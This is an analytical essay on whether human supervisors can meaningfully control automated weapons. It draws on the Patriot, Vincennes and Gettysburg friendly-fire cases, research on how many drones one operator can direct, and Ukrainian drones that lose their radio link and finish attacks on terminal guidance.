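In *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*, Leins doubts that a supervisor can do much once a system is running. She contrasts such a supervisor with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged an alarm of incoming American missiles to be false. Leins thinks someone on the loop almost certainly could not pause and question the machine as Petrov did.

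Annett and Giordano also cite Directive 3000.09 as requiring human involvement in every engagement, which it does not. Their case for keeping people involved doesn't depend on the directive, but a commander who believed the rule existed might see less need for the checkpoints they propose. The essays contain no experiments, so it is unknown whether those checkpoints would help officers catch more errors. The checkpoints would also take time, and Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a Pentagon memo that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

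Nichols takes the opposite view from the National Defense University essays, arguing that officers should command agents as subordinates. Commanders would give agents a mission, let them work even when out of contact, and take responsibility for the risk. Nichols's practical experience comes from a hobby, running agents that search for underpriced computer hardware, where a mistake costs some money. Nichols accepts that an agent, unlike a human subordinate, can't be held to account.

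His idea of qualifying agents task by task is more persuasive, because their abilities are uneven. He notes that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. The brigade could qualify a model to calculate fuel and march times, since its engineers can work out the right answers and count the model's errors. They could also test whether its choice between the bridge and the ford stays the same when the question is reworded or the commander has the opposite preference, but passing would show only that the model is consistent.

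## Can a supervisor stop a weapon in time?

A brigade planning a river crossing has all night, but a warship's crew may have less than a minute to deal with an incoming missile. If ten missiles arrive together, nobody can approve ten separate shots. The case for putting a human on the loop is that the weapon can fire at machine speed without waiting for approval, while a supervisor can still call off the shot if the target turns out to be an airliner.

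This works only if four premises hold:

1. The supervisor notices that something is wrong.
2. The supervisor understands the situation well enough to overrule the machine.
3. There is time to do so.
4. There is a stop that works, and somebody uses it.

### How many seconds there are

A short calculation gives the time available. If a ship's radar detects a missile at distance $R_d$, and the ship must hit it no closer than $R_s$, the time left for a person to decide is

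$$t = \frac{R_d - R_s}{v} - m$$

where $v$ is the missile's speed and $m$ is machine time, meaning the seconds the software needs to process the track plus the seconds the interceptor needs to reach the missile.

Suppose the radar detects the missile at 25 km, the last safe intercept is at 3 km, and machine time is 12 seconds. The missile has 22 km to cover. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, that takes 73 seconds and leaves about 61 to decide. At 900 metres per second it takes 24 seconds and leaves about 12. Tripling the speed removes four fifths of the decision time, because the machine still needs its 12 seconds. Late detection, for instance of a missile that skims the waves below the horizon, can remove the rest:

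| Distance at detection | Time to decide, 300 m/s | Time to decide, 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 61 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 15 km | 28 seconds | 1 second |
| 10 km | 11 seconds | None |

These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system. They are also optimistic, because they assume that the first interceptor hits. If the crew reserves ten seconds for a second shot, only two of the 12 seconds remain.

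The supervisor gets the full time only if the weapon waits until the last safe moment to fire. If it fires as soon as it has classified its target, the supervisor has only the interceptor's flight time to reconsider, and only if someone can abort the interceptor in the air. Whoever sets the delay is trading the risk to the ship from waiting against the risk of shooting down a misidentified aircraft by firing early.

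The volunteers who sorted objects with a decision tree took 9 to 15 seconds per object. A supervisor with 61 seconds could repeat such a check several times or ask a colleague, but one with 12 seconds has time for only one hurried check, and only if they were already looking at the right track.

Real attacks can come closer than either example. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away in the Red Sea, according to Lendon's CNN report, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. At 300 metres per second, the missile would have been five or six seconds from the ship. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* reports that US destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, which is over 40 seconds away at the same speed. A defence official quoted in Military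 Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) would not say why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped this one.

### What the automatic modes do

The Gravely used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute at targets that get past a ship's other defences. In automatic mode it detects and fires on incoming targets within preset limits. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, describes the supervisor of such a mode as having at most a "time-restricted veto". Lord Astor of Hever told the British parliament in 2014 that a human must authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. When a crew has left the gun in automatic mode, that authorisation is presumably the decision to switch it on.

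Aegis works on a larger scale, linking a warship's radar, computers and missiles. It can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). It can automate the sequence from tracking to firing, but crews don't have to use it that way. They can give a ship's combat system standing rules, which the navy calls doctrine. A US specification for ship manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes crews entering doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". A crew might, for example, allow automatic fire only at fast, low objects approaching from a hostile coast. When there is only a second or two to respond, the human decision that counts is writing such a rule, hours before the missile appears.

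*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, which Hawley worked on for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop and can halt an engagement or abort the missile in flight.

Missile defence suits supervision better than most military tasks. Few harmless objects fly fast towards a ship, and a missile has nobody on board. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, accepted in 2020 that systems such as Phalanx seem to stay within meaningful human control. Its reasons were that they work within tight limits, attack munitions rather than people, and let a human override them. *Meaning-less Human Control* objects that a supervisor also needs a good picture of what is in the sky and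 some insight into how the software picks its targets, which supervisors don't always have.

How well automatic fire works also depends on what else is flying. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft. In early studies, Hawley found the software too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft, and when the army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the army came out of the war confident in it.

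### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine did damage. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what happened:

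1. The Tornado began its descent. Its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars.
2. The battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the crew.
3. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. No answer came.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, within their rules of engagement, and killed both airmen.

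The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. A second, unencrypted IFF mode might have identified the aircraft, but the missile battery had not loaded the codes. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and had little idea what else was in the air.

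The crew therefore had time and could have held fire by not launching, but they had no reason to. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed. The army, however, had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. By then commanders had apparently decided they wanted a second look before each shot. Batteries stayed in automatic mode with their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

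About a week later, a battalion's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars placed close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

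An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. The safeguard had in effect turned "get ready" into "fire", and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

### What investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success and found three shortfalls behind the friendly fire. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly, as many exercises had already shown. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust its software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a war in which coalition aircraft flew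 some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

With that ratio, a silent transponder is weak evidence of an enemy. If just one sortie in a hundred had flown with faulty IFF, 410 friendly flights would have been silent, compared with nine enemy missiles. The two shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 sorties, but 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the errors to well before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. He later called an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". He had warned of these problems in an unpublished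 1992 paper, and one of the army's investigators told him he had predicted everything that happened.

Hawley led the army's own study of these human failings, so he is well informed but not detached. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board agree with him that the crews were too trusting. The Tornado case also suggests that requiring approval before each shot may not have been enough, because by the ministry's account the crew themselves launched the missile, relying on the same wrong label.

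### Four minutes on the Vincennes

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had more time and better data than either Patriot crew, but killed far more people. On 3 July 1988 they shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, with 290 people on board. They decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

The crew may just have misread the screen, which would mean they neither overruled the machine, as some accounts say, nor deferred to it, as others say. According to the official investigation, as *Machine Failing* recounts it, Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might.

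The display made that easy because it gave the aircraft's altitude but not whether the altitude was rising or falling. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, while fighting Iranian speedboats. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. Some of the crew may also have confused altitude with range, which really was falling.

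Another possible explanation involves track numbers, which crews use to refer to aircraft. Aegis may have automatically replaced the airliner's number with one entered by another ship, then given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the descending Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. Nobody has established which of these explanations is right.

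In each of these cases, the second premise fails although the third holds. Extra time helps a supervisor only if they can use it to learn something new, and the crew of the Vincennes might have spent another minute comparing numbers and reached another wrong answer. A supervisor who misreads correct data can also veto a good decision, so the same display could have left the ship undefended against a real attacker.

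### Why watchers take over badly

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre after the 2003 shootdowns, asked Hawley how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory work on vigilance showed that boredom is part of the problem, but the panic has separate causes.

Somebody who controls a system by hand learns along the way which track appeared first, which aircraft has a faulty transponder, and which radar has been giving trouble. Someone who only watches the system make decisions has to work out the reasons for them from the screen. Hawley reports considerable evidence that people who only watch are slower to detect a problem and to act on it. If reconstructing the situation takes 20 seconds, the supervisor has about 41 seconds left against the slow missile and none against the fast one.

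Skills also fade without practice. The automation handles the routine cases, so the person handles only the abnormal ones, with less experience to draw on than an operator who does the job by hand. Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground", where the automation still needs supervision but the person is not involved enough to correct its failures.

The same thing happens outside the military. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises an officer's study of Air France flight 447, which crashed after its autopilot lost airspeed data and disconnected, leaving the pilots to take over abruptly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Weeks earlier,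 Tesla's president had tested the system and reported missing motorway exits because of emails and calls. Drivers and airline pilots work in different conditions from missile crews, but both had a strong personal interest in noticing the problem, so motivation alone evidently isn't enough.

### A stop that nobody ordered

The fourth premise failed in the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, guarding an aircraft carrier against Houthi attacks, fired a missile at each of two American F/A-18s that were coming in to land. The first crew ejected before the missile reached their jet. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

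The captain, not an automated system, decided to fire, but the crew depended on automated identification that had failed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF and its data link with other units had broken down repeatedly, and that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was out. They mistook the jet for a Houthi cruise missile. Investigators judged the decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given what the captain could have known, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

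Somebody then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after that call. The War Zone adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. An immediate order might still have come too late for the second jet. But the ship had also targeted a third, and only the crew's own restraint protected it during those five minutes.

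On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The investigation has only begun, so nobody can yet attribute the loss to automation or to people.

### What happens if nobody answers

One remedy is to make the weapon hold fire by default. A US Navy training slide, *Battle Group Operations*, describes low weapon postures in which the ship can't fire until operators act. If the supervisor is inattentive, this protects friendly aircraft but leaves the ship exposed to attack.

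Which default is better depends on the chance $p$ that a track really is a missile. If the supervisor is equally likely to respond too late under either default, and every shot or incoming missile hits, firing by default costs fewer lives when

*p × deaths if a missile gets through > (1 − p) × deaths if the weapon shoots down an aircraft*

Suppose a missile would kill 20 people. If the track might instead be a jet with two aboard, firing by default saves more lives on average once the chance of a missile exceeds 9%. If it might be an airliner with 290 aboard, the chance has to exceed 94%. A single default for every kind of track therefore makes little sense. In 2003, nine of the ten tracks that US Patriot units engaged as ballistic missiles really were ballistic missiles, while the only one they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A system that fired automatically on apparent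 ballistic missiles and held fire on apparent anti-radiation missiles would have suited that war better, though a single anti-radiation case proves little.

Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. Keeping the launchers on standby was an improvised way to hold fire, and it failed because making them ready also released the weapon. A safer design would have separate commands for readying a launcher and releasing the weapon, and would let the supervisor hold fire on one doubtful track while the system kept shooting at the rest.

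Holding fire on everything can be just as dangerous. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, and it was luck that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation is right against a mass missile attack, when a supervisor who intervenes too much could get people killed.

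### Earlier warnings and harder rehearsals

Staged alerts can help a supervisor use the available time better, though 12 seconds is too short for them. If there are 61 seconds, the system might first announce an unidentified track, then show the software's identification and the reasons for it with 40 seconds left, and start a countdown at 15. The supervisor would start assessing the track before having to decide.

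The most useful alerts might warn operators about problems with the evidence rather than about threats. A warning that the IFF was down would have given the Gettysburg's crew a reason to doubt their screens. After the Tornado's loss, a senior British commander recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. *Machine Failing* argues that Aegis should have alerted operators when it reassigned a track number. Alerts that only tell people to pay attention have a weaker record. In 2023, Tesla made such alerts more prominent and added a lockout for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. Four months later, American regulators opened an investigation into whether the changes had worked.

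Operators also need to rehearse taking over, in scenarios they can't predict. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". An Air Force officer's thesis summarised by Air University recommends practising both with and without the automation, so that operators know what it can do and can manage if it fails. Before the Vincennes disaster, US government auditors had found that Aegis crews in tests could roughly predict the direction, timing and type of the mock threats, so passing showed only that a crew could handle an attack it expected.

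After 2003, the army added further oversight of decisions to fire, put similar incidents into its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that it had not made the training much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews were still having the same kinds of incident, particularly when events did not go as planned.

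## How many machines can one person direct?

A Patriot crew watches only one weapon system and can still struggle to overrule it. Armies short of soldiers now want one person to direct five drones, or a hundred. Researchers call the number of machines one person can direct at once "fan-out". It ranges from one to more than a hundred, depending mostly on whether the person steers each machine, gives it tasks, or sets a goal for the whole group. Approving attacks is a separate job that does not scale in the same way.

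### The basic formula

The usual estimate, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003, needs only two numbers:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{time a machine can be left alone}}{\text{time each interaction takes}} + 1$$

Suppose each of the brigade's drones can fly for 120 seconds before it needs new instructions, and giving those instructions takes the officer 30 seconds. The officer can then direct five drones, because after instructing the first, there are 120 seconds to instruct the other four before the first needs attention again. If each interaction takes 60 seconds, the officer can direct only three.

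This assumes the officer never pauses. Each drone takes up 30 of every 150 seconds, so five drones fill the officer's time completely. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay under that limit, the officer could direct only three drones.

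The formula also assumes that no drone ever has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the bottom of the fraction:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{time alone}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

If each drone waits 30 seconds before the officer gets to it, the officer can direct three drones instead of the original five. If each waits 90 seconds, the number falls to two. Even this version of the estimate is meant as an upper limit rather than a prediction.

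### Four drones in a simulator

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Most of the participants were serving officers or military trainees. The drones flew planned routes by themselves. The participants rerouted them when plans changed, and most also had to arm and fire the weapons. One group was on the loop, with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds.

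Participants took an average of 82 seconds to deal with a drone's problem once they turned to it. A drone waited 35 seconds if they were busy with another one, and 264 seconds if they hadn't noticed that it needed attention. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions matter more than the seconds.

In the harder sessions, including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was 36% for the group with automatic firing, so automating that step did not stop people losing track of their drones. One version of the software, which recommended ways to smooth out the schedule, backfired because people became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. Only three people used each version, so that result is weak evidence at best.

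Other experiments put the limit at about a dozen machines or fewer when each is directed individually. In a simulated search task by Olsen and Wood, summarised in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), adding robots beyond about eight brought little further benefit. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising drone fleets, reports pilot studies in which each drone needed attention from its operator about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS took about 38 seconds. If every interaction took that long, one person could direct about seven drones.

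### When several drones ask to attack

Fan-out is an average, but requests for the operator's attention bunch together. If five drones each need attention a fifth of the time, at independent moments, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots would keep one operator busy only 9% to 31% of the time, but cautions that such averages do not limit simultaneous alerts or waits.

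Requests to attack tend to arrive together. If the brigade sends five drones to the same wood, they will probably all find the tanks and send requests within a minute or so of each other.

With a human in the loop, the queue delays attacks. If each approval takes 30 seconds, the fifth drone waits two and a half minutes, by which time a truck moving at 36 km/h has gone 1.5 km. With a human on the loop, drones may attack before the officer has checked their targets. Suppose all five drones start a 30-second countdown together and the officer needs ten seconds to check each target. The officer checks three, and the other two drones attack unchecked. With a dozen drones, nine would attack unchecked, so one operator fairly clearly could not manage the dozen on-the-loop weapons that Human Rights Watch asked about whenever the targets appear together.

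Approving a group of targets can shorten the queue. If all five drones are to attack the same three tanks, one decision can cover them, and the weapons would still count as semi-autonomous under the US definition. Group approval doesn't help if each drone has found a vehicle in a different village.

### Steering, tasking and setting goals

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described the baseline for military uncrewed aircraft in 2019 as at least one operator per vehicle. To direct many machines, a person has to give fewer commands than there are machines.

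In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues explain this by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If every robot needs its own orders, doubling the number of robots doubles the work. If the robots must cooperate closely, the work can more than double. For example, an operator using two robots to push a box by its corners has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight. But if one order sets a whole group to work, effort may hardly grow. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, found support for both ends of this range. Manual control produced the highest workload, while with some methods of group control the workload did not change significantly with swarm size.

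Each step towards larger numbers costs the person some knowledge of the individual attack:

| Form of command | Machines per person | What the person can know about each attack |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | One | What the drone's camera shows, up to the strike |
| Assigning tasks | A few, up to about a dozen | A picture of the target when the drone asks for approval, but little of what happened before |
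| Setting a goal for the group | Over a hundred | The area, period and type of target, plus any individual targets that somebody has time to look at |

An officer who directs more drones tends to know less about each strike. An officer steering one drone towards three tanks can see a farmhouse nearby, and can turn the drone away if the crews climb out with their hands up. An officer assigning tasks to eight drones will probably be looking at another screen if a family runs into the farmhouse. An officer who has told sixty drones to search four square kilometres learns that the software has found eleven tanks and where they are. If the drones were also ordered to attack, the officer may know no more about each strike than a commander who sends out a drone with no human in the loop.

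### A swarm at Fort Campbell

The best evidence on large groups comes from DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), which aimed for swarms of up to 250 small air and ground robots for fighting in cities. Its last field exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Taranta and colleagues report that one user on the team from the defence company Northrop Grumman, one of two teams taking part, controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

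The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, measured its commanders' workload. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the town and chose "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. Software then picked suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes. Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University.

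Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3%, counted as overload. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the radio network was failing and the team was restarting the system. On the day official visitors came, one commander tried to get 91 real vehicles moving at once, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes indicated overload.

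This is impressive, but the test was small and the conditions were favourable. The only two commanders had both helped to develop the system over four years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the figures for visual workload, probably one of the main burdens, came from a model. Some of the vehicles were simulated, since the commander on the visitors' day deployed 103 different vehicles over the whole shift but only 91 real ones were available. The team's largest shift, with 140 real vehicles, had two commanders.

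The single commander still relied on other people to swap batteries, watch for accidents and keep the network running. Taranta and colleagues divided their own team into five roles, with different people commanding the mission and operating the swarm.

The commanders' comments suggest that workload depended more on the form of command than on the number of robots. One commander felt "red lined" when the software mixed up real and simulated vehicles and could not be trusted to choose between them. The commander had to pick out vehicles individually, in effect going back from setting goals to assigning tasks. At another point, the commander kept giving orders even though position reports were at least half a minute late, and afterwards described this as "flying blind."

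The biggest limitation for weapons is that nobody had to identify a target. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood for civilians, enemy fighters and bombs. A robot read the tag, looked up its meaning and responded, "neutralising" an enemy by Bluetooth. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software, with its errors and confidence scores, might add to the commander's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles kept losing contact. Inside buildings there was no live link. A commander who had to approve each attack would often have had to decide without a picture of the target.

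A DARPA contest for robots exploring underground gives some idea of how checking robots' reports adds to a supervisor's workload. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes one team's robots, which were designed to need very little human help. In the first field event, however, the team's only supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew.

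### Ratios in Ukraine

The ratios reported from the war in Ukraine are much lower than those at Fort Campbell. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has assigned one operator to a whole raid by five bomber drones to save manpower. Five is well within the range of the laboratory experiments. The ratio alone doesn't show who chose the targets, or whether anyone else checked them.

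Claims that one person can direct larger numbers of machines need some care. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war and notes that people routinely apply it to Russia's mass attacks with Shahed drones. Drones launched on the same night are not necessarily directed by one person or cooperating with each other.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system already used at the front for cargo rather than strikes. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't say how many drones each operator controls.

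This combines group command on the way with steering at the end, so the time spent steering limits how many drones one operator can handle. If each drone needs three minutes of manual control, one operator can handle at most 20 arrivals an hour, however many drones are in the air. A cargo drone that arrives before the operator is free may be able to circle behind friendly lines, but an attack drone circling over enemy positions is more likely to be shot down. That risk gives commanders a reason to let software handle the final approach too.

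### Flying a hundred drones, approving a hundred attacks

Claims that one operator can direct a hundred drones are usually about controlling their movement. Suppose that the drones are also armed, that each finds one possible target an hour, and that the operator has to approve every attack. At 30 seconds each, the approvals take 50 minutes of every hour. The operator is then busy 83% of the time, which is above the 70% limit, not counting any time spent giving the drones orders.

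Ten-minute checks would keep 17 reviewers busy without a break, or require 24 if each is to be busy less than 70% of the time. An army could still need far fewer people, with one swarm commander and 24 reviewers instead of a hundred pilots, provided the radio links can carry the pictures. If it keeps only one operator, it has to cut the number of targets, shorten the checks, or let the drones attack without approval.

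## What remains of human control when the link is lost?

An officer who approves each attack needs to receive a picture from the drone and send back an answer. Both usually travel by radio, and in Ukraine the radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres before the target. The drone then crashes, flies on blindly, or finishes the attack by itself. If it finishes the attack, any human control has to come from choices that people made before the link failed.

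### Why links fail near the target

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching the drone's camera feed through goggles. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports statistics he kept on his team's flights over six months as a volunteer. Enemy jamming, which drowns out the control signal with radio noise, brought down the drone on 31% of flights. Jammers on his own side brought it down on about another 3%, and interference from other drones on the same frequency did so on at least 3% more.

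Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. A drone flying at 72 km/h covers 20 metres a second, so it spends its last 10 to 15 seconds within jamming range, when the pilot needs to steer most precisely.

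Terrain can break the link without any jamming. The control signal needs a fairly clear line between the two antennas, and over perfectly flat ground the greatest distance in kilometres is about

$$4.1\left(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the heights of the antennas in metres. If the pilot's antenna is on a 10-metre mast, a drone 40 km away drops below the horizon when it descends past about 43 metres, so it loses contact during its dive. A drone 200 km away would have to stay above roughly 2,000 metres. Hills and buildings make this worse.

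Even a working link can be too slow. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck moving at 36 km/h travels 20 to 30 metres.

Instead of handing the last part of the flight to software, some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and which keeps the pilot in control until impact. But Jajcay says that 10 km of cable roughly doubles the price and that the drone can't circle a target without risking a tangle. A satellite link reaches much further, but it is also expensive. Russia's Molniya attack drone initially cost about $300, and the version with a satellite link and better optics costs about $5,000, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. An army that uses thousands of drones a month therefore has a strong financial reason to accept losing the link.

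### From lock-on to impact

Terminal guidance lets the pilot make the decision before the link fails. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse near Borysivka, where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. On the third attempt, a Ukrainian pilot used a Bumblebee, a drone made by a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot and navigator compared the camera image with a map, agreed that they had the right building, and released the drone. It lost its signal on the way down but still hit the outside wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt any Russian soldiers.

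With the guidance kits now common in Ukraine, such an attack goes roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area by hand and looks for a target.
2. The pilot puts a cursor on an object, and an enlarged image of it appears in a corner of the screen.
3. The pilot flips a switch to lock on.
4. The software finds the marked object in each new camera image and corrects the drone's course towards it.
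5. The link drops, but the software needs nothing more from the pilot and carries on.
6. The drone hits the object and explodes.

The human decides at step 3. The pilot can still call off the attack until step 5, but nobody can after that. A test pilot for the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics called off the attack several times, pulling the drone away just before it hit a colleague's car.

The software may not identify what it is following. CSIS reports that the Molniya's software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, and does not classify it as a tank or anything else. This is simple and cheap, and it can be enough if the pilot has identified the target correctly. But if the pilot has marked an ambulance, the software cannot detect the mistake.

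Longer lock-on ranges make the attack harder to jam, but they also lengthen the time the drone flies without human control. NORDA's early kits could guide a drone over the last 400 metres, which takes 20 seconds at 72 km/h. By summer 2025 the range was 2,000 metres, or 100 seconds at the same speed. In that time, the crew of a stationary tank can climb out and surrender, or a family can come out of a farmhouse.

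### What the hit rates measure

Published hit rates suggest that terminal guidance helps a great deal, but none comes from a controlled comparison:

| Who supplied the figure | Without terminal guidance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian operators and manufacturers, interviewed by CSIS in 2024 and early 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Jajcay, from his own team's flights in 2024 and 2025 | 43% | No figure |
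| The Bumblebee's sales pamphlet, as reported by DroneXL (2026) | No figure | Over 70% |

The rows count different things. Jajcay counted a hit only if the drone reached the intended target and its charge exploded. His rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions that his team declined because of weather, faults or interference. The people CSIS interviewed accepted a hit anywhere on a tank or trench. CSIS also says that autonomous navigation makes success three or four times as likely, but a rise from 15% to 75% is fivefold. The figures are probably rough estimates by experienced people rather than counts.

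Jajcay's statistics allow a rough check. Jamming and interference caused about 37% of his team's flights to fail. If software had rescued all of those flights and they had succeeded as often as the others, the hit rate would have risen from 43% to 68%. To reach 75%, the software would also have to correct some of the pilots' own mistakes, which is possible because even experienced pilots often hit trees and power lines. But software can't rescue a drone that the enemy jams before the pilot has found a target, and it can't fix dud warheads, which ruined about 10% of the team's flights.

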